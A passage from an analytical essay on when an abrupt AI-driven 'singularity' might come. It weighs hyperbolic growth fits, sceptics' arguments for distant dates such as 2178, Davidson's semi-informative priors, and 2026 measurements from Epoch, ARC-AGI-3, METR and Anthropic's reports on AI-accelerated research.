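That last probability applies only if the model is correct, and Roodman says in a note that his ranges leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. Someone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the model stops applying should be much less certain of an explosion than that number implies.

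Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking whether it predicted what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, so the economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier data. This is some evidence for Hanson's view that industry was a new mode of growth. Since 1990, output has been consistently low relative to the simulated paths.

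The gap is easier to see in growth rates. Roodman's simpler curve, without the shocks, gives $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Those two figures imply a growth rate of about 1.79 divided by the years remaining until 2047, or 6.4% in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of about 3.7% a year. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) found that growth had become approximately exponential, with a rate of 2.7% in 2014. The level of output in 2019 was still within about 7% of Roodman's curve, just as population was still close to von Foerster's long after its growth rate had peaked. The curve requires growth of about 9% by 2027, so it will be easy to tell whether the world is following it.

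*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) again gives a median of 2047. The paper is Roodman's 2020 analysis, so it isn't a new estimate that confirms the old one.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used a different method in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* and got a slightly later date, 2052, give or take ten years. They fitted both population and economic data with curves that oscillate faster and faster as they approach the singular year. Rein Taagepera had already fitted the world output data available in 1976 and got 2005, according to Korotayev, who later found the same year in Maddison's figures. Hyperbolic curves fitted to output have given 2005, 2047 and 2052, and 2005 passed without a singularity.

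### Why some people still defend the curves

Roodman argues that his curve is a special case of standard economic models, which is a good reply to the usual complaint that curve fitting has no theory behind it. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of four inputs (labour, capital, education and technology) and produces one unit of output a year. After a generation, reinvestment has doubled all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The economy can therefore invest four times as much in the next generation, which adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36, so the growth rate has gone up without being assumed to.

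Economists usually prevent this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever society spends on it. Roodman thinks that assumption is harder to justify than acceleration. But when he added natural resources that economic growth uses up, output in his model shot upward and then crashed. He concluded that the human system is unstable, not that explosive growth is inevitable. A later report by Open Philanthropy found explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

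Theory can support acceleration without supporting a date. Ord gives a general way to calculate the singular year. If *A* is the level of capability and f(A) is how fast it grows at that level, a small gain *dA* takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up all the gains from today's level A₀ to infinity gives the total time:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of f(A) = 0.1A² per year. It becomes infinite after ten years, and five of those come after it has passed 2. Half of the forecast period therefore depends on how growth behaves at levels more than twice as high as any in the data. A small change in f(A) can also mean that capability never becomes infinite, as in Moravec's double exponential.

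Like Sandberg, Ord thinks a hyperbola can be useful even if nobody expects growth to become infinite. He adds that the curve could fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capabilities before growth hit some limit. That is a good reason to take the predicted growth seriously, but it doesn't support the date the formula gives for infinite growth.

In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues for taking the old curves seriously. He claims that population growth drove technological growth, so the slowdown in population growth in the 1960s cancelled the singularity. Machinery made up for some of the lost population growth, but the process of turning wealth into more researchers slowed down. AI might restart that process by letting people turn money into researchers directly. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

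If they are right, the feedback in the old curves was real and could return in a stronger form, but the old date would no longer apply. Von Foerster's constants describe how quickly people had children and learned from one another, and Roodman's describe economies in which people did the research. A new curve would have its own constants and would start when machines could do enough of the work. Records from before then contain neither those constants nor the starting date.

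## The year 2178 and other distant dates

Most dates that people have drawn from growth curves have already passed or fall before 2065. The year 2178 is more than a century later, and our searches found nobody who gives a reason for choosing it. We can still ask what would have to happen for the jump to come in 2178, and how good the case is for any date that far away.

### What a jump in 2178 would require

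The nearest figure to 2178 that we found is 2168. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser reproduces the answers from one group, drawn from the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Their median year was 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance, but their mean for a 90% chance was 2168.

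A few very late answers can pull a mean far above the median. If 29 people say 2070 and one says 5010, for example, the mean is 2168. The survey's figure is also for when AI would be nearly certain, while the same group's mean year for an even chance was 2072. So the survey does not support 2178 as a median date.

For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers when there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200, the latest of the 18 answers.

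We could also get 2178 by changing the inputs to an older forecast. Kurzweil's 33 doublings of computing power would run from 2020 to 2178 if each took about four years and nine months instead of nine months. Hanson's forecast matches 2178 only by coincidence. Its eight doublings, at 19 years each, take 152 years, which is the time from 2026 to 2178, but Hanson's count starts when industry took over, and the economy has already completed some of those doublings.

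An interruption seems a more plausible reason for a delay until 2178 than steady but very slow progress. Muehlhauser's list of possible disruptions includes the collapse of society and a decision to stop developing AI because of safety concerns. Suppose governments banned the most capable systems for a century while computers kept improving. When the ban ended, developers would have a lot of spare hardware, so the jump might be large as well as late. But its date would depend on politics, so nobody could work it out from trends in computing.

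Anyone who expects a jump in 2178 also has to believe that human-level AI will either stay out of reach until shortly before then, or arrive early and remain at about the human level for a very long time. Someone who expects gradual change could instead believe that human-level AI will arrive in 2050 and superintelligence in 2178.

### Reasons to expect a long wait

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued for a distant date in *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 reply to Kurzweil's book. He said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia". He counted even a date just before 2300 as "near", so he would have found 2178 too early.

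Aaronson's main reason was that people couldn't yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. In theoretical computer science, researchers can often state a problem exactly and know what would count as a solution, but still have no idea how to find one. He compared such problems to mountains. Mathematicians eventually reached some of the highest peaks, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest earlier climbers couldn't tell how far they were from the top.

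He also argued that progress in a field doesn't mean its final goal is close. As a student he had programmed football-playing robots, which taught him a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He thought AI was making exciting progress, but he saw nothing in the history of science to suggest that a field must either reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes or be failing. His argument is a useful caution against assuming that a rising curve must lead to human-level AI.

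Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. I think Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, since climbers who can't see the top of a mountain can't tell that it is far away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

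Two other sceptics, Paul Allen and Michael Shermer, thought that people would have to understand the mind before they could build one. In a 2011 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied Allen's "complexity brake" argument to the human brain, and predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near. Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in *In the Year 9595* (Scientific American, 2012) that human-level AI was "centuries away". He pointed out that scientists had mapped a roundworm's whole nervous system and still didn't know how the worm "thinks", and that a human mind is billions of times more complex.

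This argument is much weaker now, because developers have built very capable systems without first understanding brains. They trained neural networks on large amounts of data, found out afterwards what the networks could do, and still don't fully understand them. Shermer also asked whether Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, knew that it had won. That question is about consciousness, and a machine might do nearly all intellectual work without feeling proud of it.

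Allen's brake could still apply if training larger networks stops working and further progress requires a deeper theory. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by fitting a series of S-shaped curves to the history of AI. In this model, the third wave of AI grows fastest around 2024 and fades around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, so the singularity may come only in the distant future. But even if the wave fades, that doesn't imply a date as late as 2178. AI has had three waves in 70 years. At that rate, about six more would fit between 2040 and 2178, and any of them might bring the breakthrough.

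Brooks warned against judging what a system understands from its performance on one task. In a 2017 essay, he gave the example of a program that could label a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether people can eat one, but the program could not answer such questions. Today's chatbots answer them easily, so the example is out of date, though the warning is still sensible.

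Shermer became suspicious whenever a prophet announced that the biggest event in human history would happen in the prophet's own lifetime, and he wanted to hear someone predict the year 2525 or 7510 instead. A forecast of 2178 avoids this objection, but that isn't evidence that the date is right. A forecaster who chooses a year that far away also has less reason to be careful, because they won't live to see whether they were wrong.

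### Who has changed their mind

In *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 blog post, Aaronson wrote that he should have taken more seriously the possibility of AI changing civilisation within a decade. In his defence, he noted that hardly anyone had predicted what neural networks would do after about 2012, and that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, which didn't happen. He gave no new date to replace his old guess, and said he didn't know whether language models would soon reach a plateau.

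He identified the mistake as putting the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he had said that his uncertainty was "in the exponent" and that for all he knew, superhuman AI was thousands of years away. But such uncertainty doesn't favour a distant date as much as he seems to have thought. Suppose that in 2009 we had given equal chances to a wait of 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000 years, and had spread each chance evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of superhuman AI would then have been one in three by 2109 and about 41% by 2178.

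Allen died in 2018, before most of the results that bear on his argument. Brooks has remained sceptical, and in 2025 he argued that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands skilfully from the methods then popular. He may be right, and that is a reason to expect a long wait for robots that can do skilled manual work, but a machine doesn't need hands to do AI research.

Recent claims in mathematics bear on the comparison between AI and mountains. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists several from one week in November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's AI system, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, that VP is not VNP. Aaronson's example of a problem with easier prerequisites was P versus NP, the question of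 whether computers can quickly find every solution that they can quickly check. VP versus VNP is a related problem in algebra that many researchers had hoped to solve first.

Bauschard himself advises caution about these claims, and a claimed proof is weak evidence until other mathematicians have checked it. If the proofs are correct, they will weaken the idea that such questions must occupy people for generations, but they won't show how far away human-level AI is, because a system can be excellent at proofs and bad at other things.

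Some people who build AI think the singularity has already begun. In *Import AI 477* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "it's evident we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI was beginning to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. Clark knows the systems well, but he admits that he is helping to cause the events he describes. If he is right, 2178 is far too late for the start of the singularity, though an abrupt jump could still come later.

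### If the chance is the same every year

We can also ask what a median date of 2178 would mean for the years around it. As an illustration, suppose that the jump has the same chance *p* of happening in every year that it hasn't happened yet. For 2178 to be the median, the chance of getting through the 152 years after 2026 without a jump must be one half:

(1 − p)^152 = 0.5

This gives a *p* of about 0.455%, or 1 in 220. The jump then has about a 10% chance of happening by 2050 and a 29% chance of happening by 2100. There is a 10% chance that it still won't have happened by 2531. So even someone whose median estimate is 2178 has good reason to prepare for a jump before 2050.

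The jump has about a 0.2% chance of happening in 2178, because it will probably come either before or after that year. The most likely year is 2027, at about 0.455%. 2178 would be more likely than the years around it only if the yearly chance stayed low for a century and a half and then rose sharply, and none of the arguments for a long wait gives a reason to expect that.

### If today is a random moment in the wait

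Shermer based his complaint on what he called the Copernican principle, that we are not special. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had used the same principle to estimate how long things last. To apply his method here, suppose that the wait for the jump began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI research, and that 2026 is a random moment in that wait. The fraction of the wait already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

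Seventy years have passed since 1956, and 2178 is 222 years after 1956. The wait continues past 2178 only if those seventy years are less than 70/222 of its total length, which has a probability of about 32%. The median date is 2096, when the wait would be twice as long as it is now.

The result depends heavily on when we think the wait began. The table uses four defensible starting dates, including around 1650, when philosophers started trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; 1945, the date of the first digital computer; and around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

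| Start of the wait | Median date | Chance that the wait outlasts 2178 |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 2402 | 71% |
| 1945 | 2107 | 35% |
| 1956 | 2096 | 32% |
| 2000 | 2052 | 15% |

2178 would be the median only if the wait had begun in 1874. The calculation also gives Shermer little support. When he wrote in 2012, 56 years had passed since 1956, so his principle gave a chance of only 56/256, or about 22%, that human-level AI was at least two centuries away.

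A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about a related method, objected to choosing a random moment in the wait for AI, because many more people are asking when it will arrive as the wait nears its end. If their number keeps doubling, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so during the last doubling. A random person who asks should therefore expect the wait to end soon.

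If the number of people asking doubles every ten years, the chance that the wait outlasts 2178 falls from 32% to about 1 in 38,000. The lower figure can't be taken literally, because the number of people asking would have to grow 38,000-fold by 2178, which would probably exceed the world's population. But we shouldn't rely on either figure when a reasonable change to one assumption has this much effect.

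### Davidson's more careful version

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, does this kind of reasoning more carefully. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at a particular body of evidence. Davidson imagines a person isolated since 1956 who receives only yearly updates on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

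He starts with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in each of *n* trials, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next. He counts each year since 1956 as one trial, which makes 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI was therefore 1/66 for the following year and 20% by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

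Davidson fixes this by letting the user choose four inputs: the date when serious efforts began, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial (the "first-trial probability"), and the number of "virtual successes". A trial could be a year or some amount of research or computing. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model behind this as a series of attempts that all have the same unknown chance of success. Our estimate of that chance falls as the failures add up.

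With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(N + n). If somebody starts with 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the chance only to 1/370. In this model, the long history of failed AI predictions that people often cite as a reason for scepticism matters little to someone who expected the project to be hard. Davidson concludes that a very low estimate for the near future has to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

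Multiplying the chances of failure for each year gives the probability that nobody has built AGI by 2178, given that nobody has by 2026:

(N − 1 + 70) / (N − 1 + 222)

When N is 1, this formula gives 70/222, the same result as the random-moment calculation. The table applies the formula to more sensible values of N, starting from 1956 and counting each year as one trial. The first row is Laplace's rule.

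| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2178 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 68% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 17% | 56% | 2145 |
| 1/83 | 14% | 50% | 2178 |
| 1/100 | 12% | 47% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 6% | 29% | 2395 |
| 1/1,000 | 2% | 12% | 3095 |

The median is 2178 if the chance in the first year was about 1/83. Davidson prefers a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and thinks values above 1/50 would be hard to justify. In this version of his model, 2178 is a bit earlier than his preferred range implies.

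Davidson bases his range on comparisons with other projects. He lists 11 cases in which scientists achieved an ambitious goal, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he assumes more cautiously that AI research had a 25% chance of succeeding in its first hundred years, which gives a value of about 1/300. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thinks people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

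Counting years also ignores how much research people do each year, so Davidson tries counting each 1% increase in total AI research as a trial. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same results as before. AI research has grown faster, at about 11% a year, so more trials happen each year and the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. When he instead counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system, the estimate rises to 15%.

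The computing version already needs updating. Davidson conservatively assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train.

Davidson then combines the versions. In his central case, those based on time, research and computing each start with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He reduces the weight of any version that made AGI by 2020 seem likely, since it didn't arrive. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimates are 1% and 5%, and his high ones are 18% and 35%.

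Even under the high estimate, AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2100 or never. This supports a distant date better than anything in the older essays, because Davidson states his assumptions and readers can change them. But he leaves out all evidence about how capable AI is and how quickly it is improving, which he acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today's systems are much closer, so the omission could now make the estimates too low.

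A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that it doesn't make sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a sensible probability. Davidson can answer part of this, because once we choose the chance of success over twenty years, it makes almost no difference whether we divide those years into months or longer trials. But there is no agreed way to choose the chance over twenty years.

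The method is also unsuitable for defending a particular year. Davidson says it spreads probability fairly evenly over the trials, so it couldn't express a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. For the same reason, it couldn't express a belief that AGI will probably arrive in 2178. With a first-year chance of 1/83, the probability that AGI arrives in 2178 is less than 0.2%, and there is a 10% chance that it won't have arrived by 3394.

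## Does measured progress show a jump?

Researchers now have several years of the capability measurements that Davidson's method leaves out, and some scores have risen sharply within months. To tell whether these rises are a jump or just fast progress, we need a rule that separates the two.

### Counting the years an advance saves

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures an advance by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrives. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now raises it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the advance is 95 years early. AI Impacts counts an advance more than ten years early as a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years early as a large discontinuity. It calls a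 discontinuity "robust" if the new point clearly breaks from a well-formed trend.

AI Impacts gathered data on 38 trends, mostly in technologies that its researchers or others suspected of having advanced abruptly. They found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in how fast a message could cross the ocean. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to show discontinuities, they treat their counts as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in this sample, only about one new data point in 70 was a large, robust discontinuity.

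Neither of the two AI trends contains a discontinuity of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without one. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, didn't produce one in image recognition either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

The rule's weakness is that its answer depends on how we draw the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they had been growing hyperbolically. Slow earlier progress also makes any advance look enormous. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structures, partly because that record had barely risen for millennia.

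AI has the opposite problem because its recent progress has been so fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete, and for years it found that this length doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a model ten years ahead of one that can do one-hour tasks could do tasks that take a person about seventy years of full-time work. A ten-year bar would therefore miss changes that anybody would call a jump. A one-year bar is more useful for AI, though it is low, since a year of progress at that rate would only take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of a little over three hours.

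### An index that rises steadily

A single test is a poor measure of a long trend because models tend to reach the top of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining nearly 40 tests. It uses a statistical model like those behind school examinations, which rates an AI model as more capable if it does well on difficult tests, and a test as more difficult if capable AI models do badly on it. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

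The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Epoch, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. A rise of 15 points a year would have brought the score to about 166 by then, so Astra was less than a month ahead of the trend. Scores in different editions of Epoch's tables differ by nearly as much as that gap.

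GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. If the older trend of 8 points a year had continued, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 154. The actual best score is about 20 months ahead of that trend. But the lead built up over more than two years and across dozens of models, so it is a change of pace, which AI Impacts records separately from a discontinuity. The table compares it with changes of pace in older technologies.

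| Trend | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubled in 104 years | doubled in 43 years | 2.4 |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |

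The scales are too different for an exact comparison, but a doubling of pace is clearly not unusual by historical standards. The printing press came with a slightly larger increase. Printing had large effects, so a modest increase in pace can still have major consequences.

Epoch AI also tested whether AI progress had changed pace once or accelerated continuously. It fitted several curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had sped up since 2023, and across those three a pair of separate straight lines predicted best. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI was already on a hyperbola, because hyperbolic and ordinary growth are hard to tell apart early on. In other work, funded by Google DeepMind, Epoch's researchers warned that a real acceleration may be more continuous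 than the single break they had looked for.

### A score that shoots up

By contrast, AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within six months. The test consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when it came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions.

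A score can do this while the ability behind it rises at a constant rate. Suppose that a model's chance of solving a puzzle depends on its ability minus the puzzle's difficulty, which we can call *x*, according to the logistic formula

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If *x* rises by one unit a month, the score goes like this:

| Month | *x* | Success rate | Gain that month |
|---|---|---|---|
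| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 3 points |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |

The model seems hopeless at the puzzles for two months, and three months later it solves nearly three quarters of them, even though nothing unusual happened to its ability in between.

If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 scores as success rates on puzzles of similar difficulty, we can use the formula to calculate *x* from them. This gives −5.3 for the March score, −0.8 for July and 0.5 for September. The raw score gained more points in the last six weeks than in the previous four months, but *x* rose at almost the same rate, by about 1.1 a month from March to July and about 1.0 a month from July to September. Three scores from two companies can't establish a straight line, and a score near zero gives only a rough value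 of *x*, but the calculation shows that the sharp rise in the score isn't evidence of a jump in ability.

The AI Impacts rule is also of little use for ARC-AGI-3, because the test has no scores from before March 2026. If we use the points gained from March to July as the earlier trend, Astra's score came about three months early.

On the same day, Astra was also tested with software that OpenAI designed to help it manage what it had seen so far, and it scored 99.9%. This raised *x* by more than the whole gain since March, although the model had not changed. Comparing a March score without this software to a September score with it would therefore show a jump that came largely from the software.

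Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about "emergent abilities". In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 0.1%, one that does so 90% of the time scores 35%, and one that does so 99% of the time scores 90%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, many of the sudden rises became smooth.

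That explains the shape of the curves, but a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so for someone who needs correct sums, the tool really does go from useless to useful in a short time. Smooth progress in ability can therefore abruptly change what people can do with AI, and a society could experience a jump that no index of ability would show.

The "steady" line on an index also depends partly on its designers' choices. *General capability*, an essay on a blog forum, argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis. A small gain in a test score may be a large gain in capability, or the reverse, and the spacing of Epoch's points depends on modelling assumptions. Similarly, nobody can show that going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. This is a good reason to prefer measures with a natural unit, such as hours.

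### Tasks measured in hours

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's January 2026 table lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

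The same update, called Time Horizon 1.1, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, much shorter than the earlier seven months. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to four months. A post on the update, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The post argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that a share can't keep rising quickly once it is large.

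One of the biggest steps between successive models came in February 2026, when the horizon went from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the old seven-month doubling trend and about five weeks ahead of the 89-day one.

METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours", and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. We can't tell from this lower bound whether the model was slightly or far ahead of the trend.

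A jump in the time horizon would be hard to measure because a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original estimates of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If a logistic curve passes through those two points, doubling the horizon would raise the model's chance on a task of nearly five hours from 50% to 60%, or one extra success in ten such tasks. METR would need many more long tasks to measure that difference well, and skilled people must first spend days doing each one. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error was already over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise.

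This means the best-known measure in natural units could not have shown a jump if one had begun in the spring of 2026.

### AI that works on AI

The case for an abrupt jump depends on machines speeding up AI research, so measurements of that research matter more than test scores. Most of these measurements come from AI companies. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the company's R&D Automation Index as a scale from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, but it had not reached AL5 in any area.

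Anthropic reports these figures about itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Like ARC-AGI-3, the index also has a pass mark, so if Claude slowly gets better at many similar tasks, a lot of them may cross from AL3 to AL4 within a few months. The rise to 26% shows that people at Anthropic work differently now, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes.

Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had said a few months earlier about Mythos 5. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers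 tend to be badly calibrated. Even if the answers are accurate, the overall speedup could be much smaller. If 55% of the work went 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about twice as fast.

Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write more lines for the same work. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

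The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

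METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

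The estimate is much less firm than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models, and not at unreleased ones, could see a single step up at Mythos and no other change of pace.

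Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR does not accept payment for its work, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. I trust the direction of the finding more than its size.

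Anthropic's position changed over the same months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. It also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

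On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic says that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A company about to sell shares may want to seem to be accelerating, but meeting the threshold also brings safety obligations, which give it a reason not to make the claim.

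By the AI Impacts rule, two years of progress in one year puts Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend. That lead just reaches the low bar, but only if the gains from several models are added together, and AI Impacts applies its rule to single advances. Anthropic's faster progress is another change of pace, about as large as the one in Epoch's index in 2024.

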